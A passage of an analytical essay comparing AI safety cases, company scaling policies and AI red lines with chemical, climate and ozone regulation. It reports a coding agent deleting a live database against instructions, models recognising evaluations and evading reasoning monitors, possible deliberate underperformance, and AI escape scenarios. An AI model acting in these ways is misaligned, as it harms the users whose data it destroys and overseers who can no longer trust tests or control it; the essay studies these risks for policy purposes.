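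The safety case must also state its assumptions, for example that someone reads the monitors' alerts. If the case depends on four independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer should be only about 81% sure of the whole case. If any one of several safeguards would be enough on its own, the case is stronger than it would be with only one of them.

Evidence of inability is the simplest to collect, but it is also the first to go out of date because the next model may be able to do what the current one can't. Anthropic expects early safety cases to rely heavily on this evidence and later ones to require the other two kinds.

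### What sets one off

Companies and regulators start this process at different points. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety-case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels". Until February 2026, Anthropic had a similar rule for AI research. If a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the rule required the company to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how it had reduced them.

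The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, was published in July 2025. A company that signs it must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks of any model in the "systemic risk" class are acceptable, normally before releasing the model and even if no test has shown it to be dangerous. The company defines tiers of capability for each risk, adds a safety margin for problems such as weak testing, and lists foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The resulting document serves much the same purpose as a safety case, though the code doesn't call it one.

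| Framework | What sets off the duty | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Review a safety case before external launch |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A model reaches a weapons threshold, or the company cannot show that it is far enough below | Apply stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A model crosses the threshold for automating junior AI research | Write an affirmative case |
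| EU code of practice, 2025 | Release of a model in the "systemic risk" class | Justify the risks to the AI Office |

The wording of a rule's trigger determines who bears the burden of proof. Some rules require safeguards only if tests show that a model is dangerous, while others require them unless tests rule the danger out. The two kinds of rule lead to different outcomes only when the evidence is unclear.

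| What the tests show | Safeguards required if danger is shown | Safeguards required unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | No | No |
| Unclear | No | Yes |
| Clearly above the threshold | Yes | Yes |

Under the rule in the middle column, a developer that tests carelessly finds nothing and can go ahead. The rule in the right column gives the developer a reason to test well, because careless testing leaves it paying for safeguards it may not need. Chemical makers have mostly operated under the middle column's rule. Scheringer and colleagues say authorities responded slowly to PFAS partly because they focused on "significant risks", which become visible only after long and widespread use, by which time whole industries depend on the chemical.

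### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic applied the stricter kind of rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At the time, the company sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its earlier models had all used ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

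Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model that might be just below the threshold therefore needed the same safeguards as one that had passed it.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but noticed that it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. The company then began preparing ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, before it knew whether that model would need them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards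 before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and continued testing. It explained that determining this takes longer the closer a model gets to the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that had improved less, remained far enough below the threshold.

The main new safeguard was a set of separate AI models, called classifiers, that scan users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block help with weapons. At first they covered only biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to look for ways around them, and introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which makes a file as large as an AI model hard to steal unnoticed.

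*Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement of the decision, describes the safeguards both as obligatory for any model that Anthropic has not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold and as a precaution that its policy allowed. The difference had no effect here because Anthropic was willing to apply the safeguards, but a less willing company could skip them if they were only optional. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

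*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so when it announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. By the time of the announcement, the company had published a higher weapons threshold, concerning help to state programmes, so outsiders could see which ability it claimed to have ruled out, but not which safeguards would have followed. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), it had also amended the ASL-3 security standard earlier that May to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. This made the standard slightly easier to meet at almost the same time as the company was being cautious about when to apply it.

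Even so, this is a good example of operational precaution. The company named one danger, treated doubt about it as a reason to act, and chose a response that let it release the model on schedule. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computation and sometimes blocked harmless questions. These drawbacks are small compared with Kunnas's moratorium, and the company could reverse its decision later, but it could not take back help already given to a terrorist.

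### How the rule stands now

The rule proved harder to apply to AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that would require an affirmative case, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as its decision.

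Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy. The original had committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version no longer bases future requirements on levels. For each capability threshold it describes the "strong argument" for safety that every frontier developer should have to make, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

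The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. The company still promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 safeguards. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to provide a separate analysis whenever it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misaligned behaviour, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

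This trigger is broader than the old one, but its consequence is weaker. A new model can set it off just by being more capable, even if nobody has judged that it might have crossed a threshold. The company then publishes an argument, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that argument is good enough. Outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, asks for it, or if a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information a reader would need to assess the risk. Reviewers can object to the company's conclusions but cannot stop a release. The strict burden of proof survives only if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors in developing a model above that threshold, in which case it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk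 is contained.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. That criticism is fair, and Anthropic's worry about competitors is also reasonable, since the experiments on cooperation suggest that restraint breaks down easily when others do not share the burden. Anthropic concedes that the main weakness of its new approach is that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

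### Whether evaluators can keep pace

Applied to AI, Persson and colleagues' test is whether companies release new models faster than anyone can assess them. By simple count the problem looks manageable, because a few companies release perhaps several dozen frontier models a year, compared with about 7,000 newly registered chemicals. A new model also tends to replace an old one, which the company can switch off, whereas PFAS stay in the rain long after a factory closes.

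But testing each model thoroughly takes a lot of work and time. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality attempts to bring out a model's capabilities. It admitted that some earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. After a model is released, customers connect it to tools and other models in combinations that no tester has tried, a problem chemists also face with mixtures of chemicals.

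Testing also becomes more expensive as models improve, a problem that chemical testing does not have. Suppose evaluators want 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 100 hours, and pay three people to attempt each one to measure its difficulty. That is 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If models' time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, evaluators will need 1,000-hour tasks a year later, and the same exercise will take about 83 years. They can hire more people, use fewer tasks or rely on estimates of difficulty. AI could help write the tests, although METR's attempt at this failed.

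Evaluators could save effort with an AI version of read-across, and the EU code already allows lighter assessment of a model that is similar to one its developer has shown to be safe. This should work for small updates. It is riskier when a developer changes its training method, and the history of CFC substitutes suggests that a replacement can avoid the original danger but introduce a new one. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 belonged to the same generation, but only one of them came close to the weapons threshold.

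Evaluators can probably keep up with the number of models, at least for the few most dangerous abilities, but they are much less likely to keep up with everything the models can do.

### When the model knows that it is a test

Unlike a chemical, an AI model can behave differently when it is being tested. Forkast reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the testing firm Apollo Research found signs in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort that the model had detected it was being evaluated. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI found still more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra that November, and in some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

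In one disputed test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking problems and left a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. An earlier model, Sol, took the shortcut most of the time, and Astra never tried to. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived, and that in about half the runs Astra reasoned about how its work would be graded. It may have behaved well because it suspected a trap. But Astra also left the shortcut alone in the runs where it didn't mention grading, which is some evidence of real improvement, unless it recognised the trap there too and did not write it down.

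Even if a model does not recognize that it is being tested, passing *n* independent tests without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be nearly 1%, or almost 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

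Now suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. The table shows the chance that it gets through 300 tests without a failure.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 41% | 3% |
| 90% | 55% |
| All | 100% |

If models recognize tests at random, at about the rate Apollo measured, the evidence weakens surprisingly little. Nearly six tests in ten still count, and a model this bad would almost certainly fail at least one of them. The evidence collapses only when models recognize nearly every test. But recognition probably isn't random, because the most dangerous-looking tests may be the easiest to spot. The measured rate also excludes any recognition that models don't mention in their reasoning. Nobody knows whether the true rate for dangerous-looking tests is nearer 41% or 90%.

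This mostly weakens evidence about a model's inclinations. Evidence of inability has a related weakness, because a model could fail on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* describes how OpenAI handles models that openly refuse a task. It counts every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. This is a practical form of precaution because it assumes danger where evidence is missing, but it doesn't catch a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer. Evidence about control is more reliable, because testers can order a model to attack the safeguards and see whether they hold, though a model that held back during the attack would undermine this evidence too.

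Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Evaluators can make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, for example by replaying real tasks, and can check what models do after release. Regulators faced the same problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

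### Where "cannot rule out" is workable

Jahnke and colleagues' distinction helps separate two similar-sounding demands. A rule requiring developers to exclude every way a model could cause a catastrophe would be purely precautionary and, like the limit of zero, could never be met. A rule about one named ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, is operational, and the period of doubt is fairly short.

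In the earlier example, the dangerous level is 100 hours, measurements could be off by a factor of 2.3, and ability doubles every 3.6 months. The company can rule out that its best model has crossed the threshold until that model scores about 43 hours (100 ÷ 2.3), and it can be sure that a model has crossed once the score reaches 230. At that rate of progress, the uncertain period between the two scores would be short, at nearly nine months. The best estimate would still be below the threshold for about half of that time, so being cautious would mean introducing safeguards roughly four months early.

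After those nine months, everyone agrees that the models are past the threshold, and the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. That is manageable if effective safeguards exist. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, met OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released it with stronger protections. For automated AI research, Anthropic thinks that adequate security would have to stop even thieves backed by leading states, and it has started research projects to find out how. If a developer can't rule out that its model has passed the threshold and doesn't yet know how to build the safeguards, the rule amounts to an order to stop. The Dutch soil limit suggests what happens to such an order when nobody has prepared for it.

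For these higher thresholds, regulators could copy the EPA and set both a goal and an enforceable limit. The goal would be no untested danger. Under the enforceable limit, developers would have to rule out each named ability down to the lowest level that current tests can reliably detect. The limit would tighten as tests improve, and developers would have to expect it to tighten considerably, as the guidelines for PFOA did.

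Neither number covers a danger that nobody has identified. Goldman's reasoning about stable chemicals is more useful for such dangers than any list of tests. The AI equivalent of persistence is a release that the developer can't take back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards when a problem appears. Once the company has published the model for anyone to download, copies will remain in use even if someone later discovers a problem. The same score on the same tests should therefore count for less if the developer plans to publish the model, and a regulator can apply that rule without knowing what will go wrong.

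## Safe and just boundaries and AI red lines: who decides what is unacceptable

Even when a regulator knows exactly what harm will occur, somebody must still decide how much of it is acceptable. The 2009 paper on planetary boundaries named four such value judgments, and the team behind it made most of them without asking anyone else. In 2023 a larger team made one of those judgments explicit by asking how many people each limit would leave exposed to harm. Campaigners for AI red lines instead start with what they consider unacceptable and then look for a way to tell when somebody has done it.

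### One limit for the planet and another for people

*Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (Rockström, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) sets limits for climate, ecosystems, fresh water, nutrients and airborne particles. Its 51 authors worked through the Earth Commission, a group of natural and social scientists that Rockström helped found in 2019. For each area, they estimated a "safe" limit meant to keep the Earth system stable. Where they found that people would still suffer significant harm within that limit, they set a stricter "just" limit. They define significant harm as widespread severe or irreversible effects, such as deaths, displacement, hunger, chronic disease and lost livelihoods. They considered justice towards other species and future generations as well as among people alive today.

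For ecosystems, fresh water and phosphorus, the team kept the just limit in line with the safe one. Three limits moved:

| Area | Safe limit | Limit once harm to people counts |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | 1.5°C | 1.0°C |
| Airborne particles in a region (optical depth, a measure of how much sunlight they block) | 0.25–0.50 | About 0.17 |
| Surplus nitrogen from farming | 61 million tonnes a year | 57 million tonnes a year |

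At 1.0°C of warming, tens of millions of people faced at least one day a year so hot and humid that the body cannot cool itself. At 1.5°C, more than 200 million could live with unprecedented average temperatures, and more than 500 million live on land that the rising sea could eventually flood. The world had warmed by about 1.2°C, so it was within the safe limit but past the just one. The limit on particle pollution became stricter because, as *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* points out, the planet may tolerate more air pollution than people can. The stricter figure comes from health guidelines, and 85% of the world's population breathes air that exceeds it. The world had crossed seven of the eight global limits. Without the standard of harm, it would have crossed six, according to Tandon (2023) in *‘Safe and just’ climate boundary has already been breached, says contested study*.

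"Safe and just Earth system boundaries" sets the safe climate limit at 1.5°C of warming and the just limit at 1.0°C. The gap depends as much on how much risk the researchers accepted as on any fact about people. The paper rates the likelihood of passing climate tipping points as moderate above 1.0°C, high above 1.5°C and very high above 2.0°C. The 2009 rule of taking the cautious end would have put the safe limit at about 1.0°C, which the paper describes as consistent with the old limit of 350 ppm. The safe and just limits would then have coincided, and considering justice would not have made the climate limit stricter. The paper acknowledges that others may prefer a lower risk than the one it accepts.

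"Safe and just Earth system boundaries" sets its just limit for warming as a conditional. If the world is to avoid exposing tens of millions of people to significant harm, warming must stay at or below 1.0°C. This form is useful because readers who would tolerate more or less exposure can see which part of the sentence to change.

The figures count people exposed to heat or flooding, not people harmed. They don't account for sea walls, air conditioning or migration, so a resident of Rotterdam counts the same as a resident of a delta with no defences. They also leave out most other effects of warming, such as failed harvests, so the total could be too high or too low. Scheringer and colleagues regret that the work on just limits has mostly left out synthetic chemicals. They suspect that evidence of unfair burdens might persuade governments to act where decades of toxicology have not.

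### Whose limits, and whose baseline

Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, reviewed a decade of criticism and added their own. Almost all of the 29 researchers who proposed the framework in 2009 were natural scientists, and none came from the Global South.

Biermann and Kim's main objection is that calling a limit a boundary moves authority from politicians to experts. Suppose a factory discharges waste into a river. When politicians set the permitted amount as an environmental target, they weigh pollution against jobs and other needs, and voters can remove them. Once the amount is treated as a natural boundary, experts identify the number and politicians only have to enforce it. This mattered little for ozone, because hardly anyone opposed restoring the ozone layer, but it matters much more for land and water, where livelihoods are at stake and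 conditions vary by region.

Under the forest limit in the 2015 revision, for example, the world should keep at least 75% of its original forest. European countries cleared most of theirs centuries ago, so the burden falls on countries that still have forests to clear. The limit includes no rule about who should give up what, and the revision explicitly left equity out.

The same global limit can affect countries very differently depending on how it is shared. Suppose two countries each emit 60 units of a pollutant and their combined limit is 100. One has 20 million people and the other has 80 million. If both cut by the same proportion, each gets 50 units. If every person gets an equal share, the small country must cut its emissions by two-thirds, to 20 units, and the large one may increase its emissions by a third, to 80. Trade complicates this calculation. Biermann and Kim cite a study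 of Switzerland which found that half of the environmental impact of Swiss consumption occurs abroad.

The Earth Commission accepts that fairness also affects whether a limit works. It cites experiments in which people in a disadvantaged position insisted on fair treatment even when they risked large losses. But it does not say how countries should divide the cuts, and it admits that meeting its limits without wider social change could seriously harm people alive today.

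The baseline is also disputed. Like the 2009 team, the Commission used the Holocene. It argued that there is no evidence that billions of people could thrive in an ice age or a much hotter world. That is true, but there could hardly be any evidence, because complex societies have never existed in such a climate. Ruth DeFries of the Columbia Climate School told Tandon that she and her colleagues had proposed "planetary opportunities" to counter limits that don't account for how well societies adapt.

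The choice of baseline affects where the limit is set. By the Commission's figures, global temperature varied by less than 0.5 to 1.0°C during the Holocene, and by less than 1.5 to 2°C in earlier warm periods between ice ages. Someone who treated all those warm periods as normal could defend a limit about a degree higher. The Holocene still seems the better baseline for climate, because people built their ports and planned their farms for its coastlines and rainfall. It is a poorer guide for land and nitrogen, because farmers feed eight billion people by departing from Holocene conditions.

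### Scientists propose, governments adopt

Defenders of the framework reply that they only offer advice. The 2015 revision stated that the framework "does not dictate how societies should develop". Jonathan Pickering and Åsa Persson, a co-author of the 2009 paper, have argued for a continuing dialogue in which experts formulate boundaries and governments negotiate "planetary targets". Joyeeta Gupta, who co-founded the Earth Commission, told Tandon that its numbers were a proposal for political debate: "We are not dictating anything to anybody."

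Critics were only partly satisfied. Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist at the University of Maryland, objected that a self-selected group that had defined a safe space for humanity would now define justice too. Biermann welcomed the attention to justice but said such definitions belong in politics. In their 2020 review, Biermann and Kim had considered it an improvement that about a third of the Commission's members were based in developing countries, but noted that the Commission had no mandate from the United Nations. They want global targets set by bodies in which poorer countries have a vote.

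The history of the 2°C target supports both sides. German government advisers proposed it in the 1990s as a "guard rail", which they described as a normative choice about which risks to tolerate. Governments adopted it in the Paris Agreement of 2015 and also agreed to pursue 1.5°C, largely because small island states, which might not survive 2°C, had insisted on it. Scientists informed the limit and governments adopted it, as the defenders say should happen, but the limit became stricter because the most vulnerable countries had a say.

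The defence is weaker where no government takes part. The Earth Commission supplies its results to a network that sets environmental targets for companies and cities, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *the story of Planetary Boundaries* (2024) reports growing use of the framework in business and finance. A company that adopts one of these numbers may do a lot of good, but no parliament has debated it.

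According to a critique published by the European Geosciences Union, there may be no need to look for a boundary when plain goals are available, such as "zero single-use plastic". Many proposed AI red lines take that simpler form.

### The red lines on offer

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of a series of closed meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Their joint statement said that no AI system should:

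- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

Most of these lines forbid abilities, and the one on seeking power forbids a behaviour. All except the line on self-copying and self-improvement depend on words of degree, such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently", that the scientists did not define.

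Governments first promised to fill such gaps in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed there to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced none.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) offer guidance for whoever eventually decides which AI risks are unacceptable. The five University of California, Berkeley researchers consulted people from companies, universities, governments and civil society at a roundtable and an online workshop. Their first draft covered only the malicious use of advanced abilities. After the consultations, and a similar shift in EU policy, they added harms such as mass discrimination and job losses, which suggests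 how much the choice of participants can affect what counts as intolerable. They recommend safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds, but say they do not explicitly draw red lines. Their definition of intolerable risk includes an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", but does not specify who must find it unwelcome.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It asked governments to agree on international red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples but left the choice of lines to governments.

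One of those organisers, a non-profit called The Future Society, then brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session in London in December 2025, part of the annual Athens Roundtable conference. Participants discussed red lines in seven areas, from child safety to nuclear weapons. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records ideas that gathered notable support, without claiming full consensus. Some lines forbid a use, such as letting AI decide a criminal sentence, while others forbid a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, or an ability, such as "superhuman persuasion".

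With less than a month left, governments have not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. They have come closest on autonomous weapons, for which many Athens participants saw existing UN talks as the natural venue. In November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported that governments meeting in Geneva had agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start drafting international rules. Experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

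The EU has gone further on a much narrower subject. Its ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act in an amendment that took effect in July.

| Red line | Who drew it, and how | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
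| Beijing statement, 2024 | Scientists from China and the West, by consensus in a closed meeting | Mostly abilities |
| Berkeley guidance, 2025 | Five researchers, after consulting experts | Nothing directly |
| Global Call, 2025 | Campaign groups and prominent signatories | Left to governments |
| Athens session, 2025 | 76 invited experts, without full consensus | Uses, behaviours and abilities |
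| EU nudification ban, 2026 | EU lawmakers, by amending a law | A use |

Ellis's objection to self-selected groups applies to every row except the last. It is generally weaker against the first four groups because they ask governments to decide, and the Berkeley researchers go furthest by leaving the lines unspecified. But only the EU's line has been through a legislature, and it binds only those who do business in the EU.

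AI red lines also raise the question of who must cut back. A worldwide ban on training more capable models would resemble the forest limit, because countries that already had powerful models could keep their advantage, and those without them would give up the chance to catch up. A ban on nudification apps would require the same minor sacrifice from nearly every country.

### What counts as losing control

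The most ambitious red lines aim to prevent people from losing control of AI, but experts disagree on what counts as losing control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use. The EU's code of practice refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* applies the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A statement from the 2025 Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety limits the term to situations that pose catastrophic and existential risks.

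Stix and colleagues describe a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database after people had told it to change nothing. The table applies the four definitions to that case and to two hypothetical ones.

| Incident | EU code | US bill | Safety report | Shanghai statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wipes a database against instructions, and staff quickly regain control | Arguably yes | Yes | No | No |
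| An agent copies itself onto outside computers, and removing it takes three months | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
| AI systems escape all control for good and threaten human survival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers have probably crossed the line many times already under the two broad definitions, but nobody has crossed it under the two narrow ones. By the time somebody did, there might be no one able to enforce the rule.

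Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control: deviation, bounded loss of control, and strict loss of control, which means human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI escaping control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They put the border between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapting a figure that US security officials had used in 2011 to define a national-level event.

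The degrees are helpful, but the measurement behind them is weak. Each scenario is supposed to have separate scores for severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), but Stix and colleagues acknowledge using the same dollar estimate for both, so the second score adds no information. An agent that did little damage but that nobody could remove would count as only a deviation, though it might be a more important warning than an expensive failure that staff fixed in an afternoon. Measuring harm in dollars also makes a disaster in a rich country look worse than one that ruins as many lives in a poor country, the sort of judgment the Earth Commission tried to expose.

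### Which red lines need a threshold

A ban on a particular use of AI doesn't require a measured threshold. To apply the rule against nudification apps, a regulator has to establish what an app does and whether the people pictured consented. The number of images and the power of the model don't matter. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon doesn't require a threshold either.

Such lines still need precise definitions. Several Athens participants wanted humans to approve every decision to use lethal force, but the report warns that an overseer may rubber-stamp what the machine suggests. An officer who approved 200 targets in an hour would spend an average of 18 seconds on each. To rule this out, a government might have to set a threshold for review, either a minimum time or a minimum standard.

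A red line on model behaviour can still require a numerical threshold. If a model copies itself to another company's computers without permission, one proven case is enough to show that it crossed the line. But a regulator who wants to stop such a model before release has to rely on tests. Tests can never show that the failure rate is zero, so the regulator must decide what rate is low enough.

Bans on abilities need a threshold from the start. Whether AI gave novices a "substantial" advantage in the 2025 laboratory trial depends on how "substantial" is defined. AI almost certainly did not raise their chance of success tenfold, but the trial's margin of error is too wide to tell whether it doubled it. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use for help with biological weapons, identifies the right danger but cannot be enforced consistently.

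The same harm can call for different kinds of red line, depending on the AI system. The Athens report includes a proposal that no publicly available AI system should be able to generate images of child sexual abuse. It also reports the view that no safeguard on a language model can be completely secure against people trying to get around it. If image generators are no more secure, the proposal would forbid every general-purpose one, much as a limit of zero would forbid every new chemical. A ban on apps made to generate these images avoids this problem. For general-purpose models, a regulator could set a threshold that developers can meet by requiring safeguards to withstand a stated amount of expert effort to break them.

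Loss of control is an outcome, so a red line set there comes too late to prevent it. Stix and colleagues recommend concentrating on where people use an AI system, what it can access and what it is permitted to do. In the database case, the company could have withheld permission to delete live data, which would have protected the data even if the agent ignored instructions. Athens participants proposed similar rules, for example that AI may recommend actions in a power grid but never carry them out without human intervention. Because these rules ban particular uses, they can be applied without measuring how capable or trustworthy the model is.

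They have limits. A capable enough system might persuade someone to give it access, and the Athens participants who wanted to restrict AI that improves itself found no obvious place to draw the line. Companies already use AI to help build its successors, so any line would have to fall somewhere on a continuous scale. A threshold seems unavoidable in that case, as does disagreement over where to set it.

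### Separating the fact from the judgment

Each of these lines combines a claim about the world with a judgment about what people should accept.

| Line | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Warming of 1.0°C | How many people face dangerous heat or flooding at each temperature? | How many is too many? |
| Nudification apps | Does the app make such images without consent? | Should anyone be allowed to offer this? |
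| Help with weapons | How much more likely is a novice to succeed? | How large an increase is intolerable? |
| Loss of control | How long would it take to regain control, and at what cost? | What delay or cost is unacceptable, and to whom? |

A limit is easier to update when the estimate of harm is kept separate from the decision about how much harm to accept. Suppose 50 million people face significant harm at 1.0°C of warming and 200 million at 1.5°C, with a steady rise in between, and governments decide to accept at most 100 million. The limit is then about 1.17°C. If better models later halve both estimates, the same decision gives a limit of 1.5°C without reopening the political argument. If governments had agreed only on "1.17°C", they would not know whether the new evidence should change it.

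It also shows what kind of disagreement people have. Some Athens participants complained that companies demand "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts against manipulation. More evidence would help if the dispute is about how often chatbots change people's minds, but it would only postpone the decision if the dispute is about whether a company may profile users to influence them.

Scientists can never fully separate assessing danger from judging what is acceptable. Their assessment will depend on whether they measure harm in deaths or dollars, and choosing the measure is a value judgment. The Earth Commission concedes that all science emerges from value systems, which researchers often leave unstated. But experts can publish their results under several measures and state each limit conditionally, as the level not to exceed if people want to avoid a given amount of harm. The Commission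 did this for warming. People with a mandate can then choose how much harm to avoid.

Within a country, a legislature usually decides what is unacceptable, but there is no equally good option internationally. Biermann and Kim favour UN bodies because poorer countries have a vote there, while some Athens participants feared that the UN's many undemocratic governments would block or weaken strict rules. Governments should find it easier to agree on red lines that need no threshold. They could agree that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon even if they disagreed completely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. To limit AI help with biological weapons, they would also have to agree on a test, a baseline and an acceptable risk.

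## The ozone boundary and company safety frameworks: what happens when a limit is crossed

A limit protects people only if someone acts when it is crossed. For most planetary boundaries, no government is required to act. Ozone is the exception, because countries agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy it. The ozone layer is now recovering. AI companies have also written down what they will do when their models reach certain thresholds, and in 2026 some of them had to decide whether to follow those plans.

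### How countries brought ozone back

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage skin, eyes and crops. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at sea level. Rockström and colleagues took 290 units as the natural level and set the limit 5% lower, at about 276. The 2026 reading of 286 is 1.4% below the natural level, a little over a quarter of the loss the limit permits.

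The clearest breach was over Antarctica. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. The global average only came close to the limit, reaching a low of roughly 5% below normal in the early 1990s, partly because particles from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had sped up the loss.

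Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before researchers announced aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs. The treaty limits the production and consumption of each chemical, not the amount of ozone. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. Officials can calculate consumption from factory and customs records.

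The original limits were too weak. They required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but some CFCs last for about a century. Suppose people release 10 units a year of a chemical that lasts 100 years on average. The amount in the air rises towards 1,000 units, and after 40 years it is about 330. If people then halve their emissions, the amount still rises, but towards 500 instead.

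A procedure for tightening its limits saved the Montreal Protocol. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and governments can then speed up the phase-out of any chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The decision binds every member without a new ratification. In 1990 governments agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries got about ten more years and a fund to cover their extra costs.

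The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and later stop exporting CFCs to them. A country that hoped to profit from everyone else's restraint would have lost customers and suppliers. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

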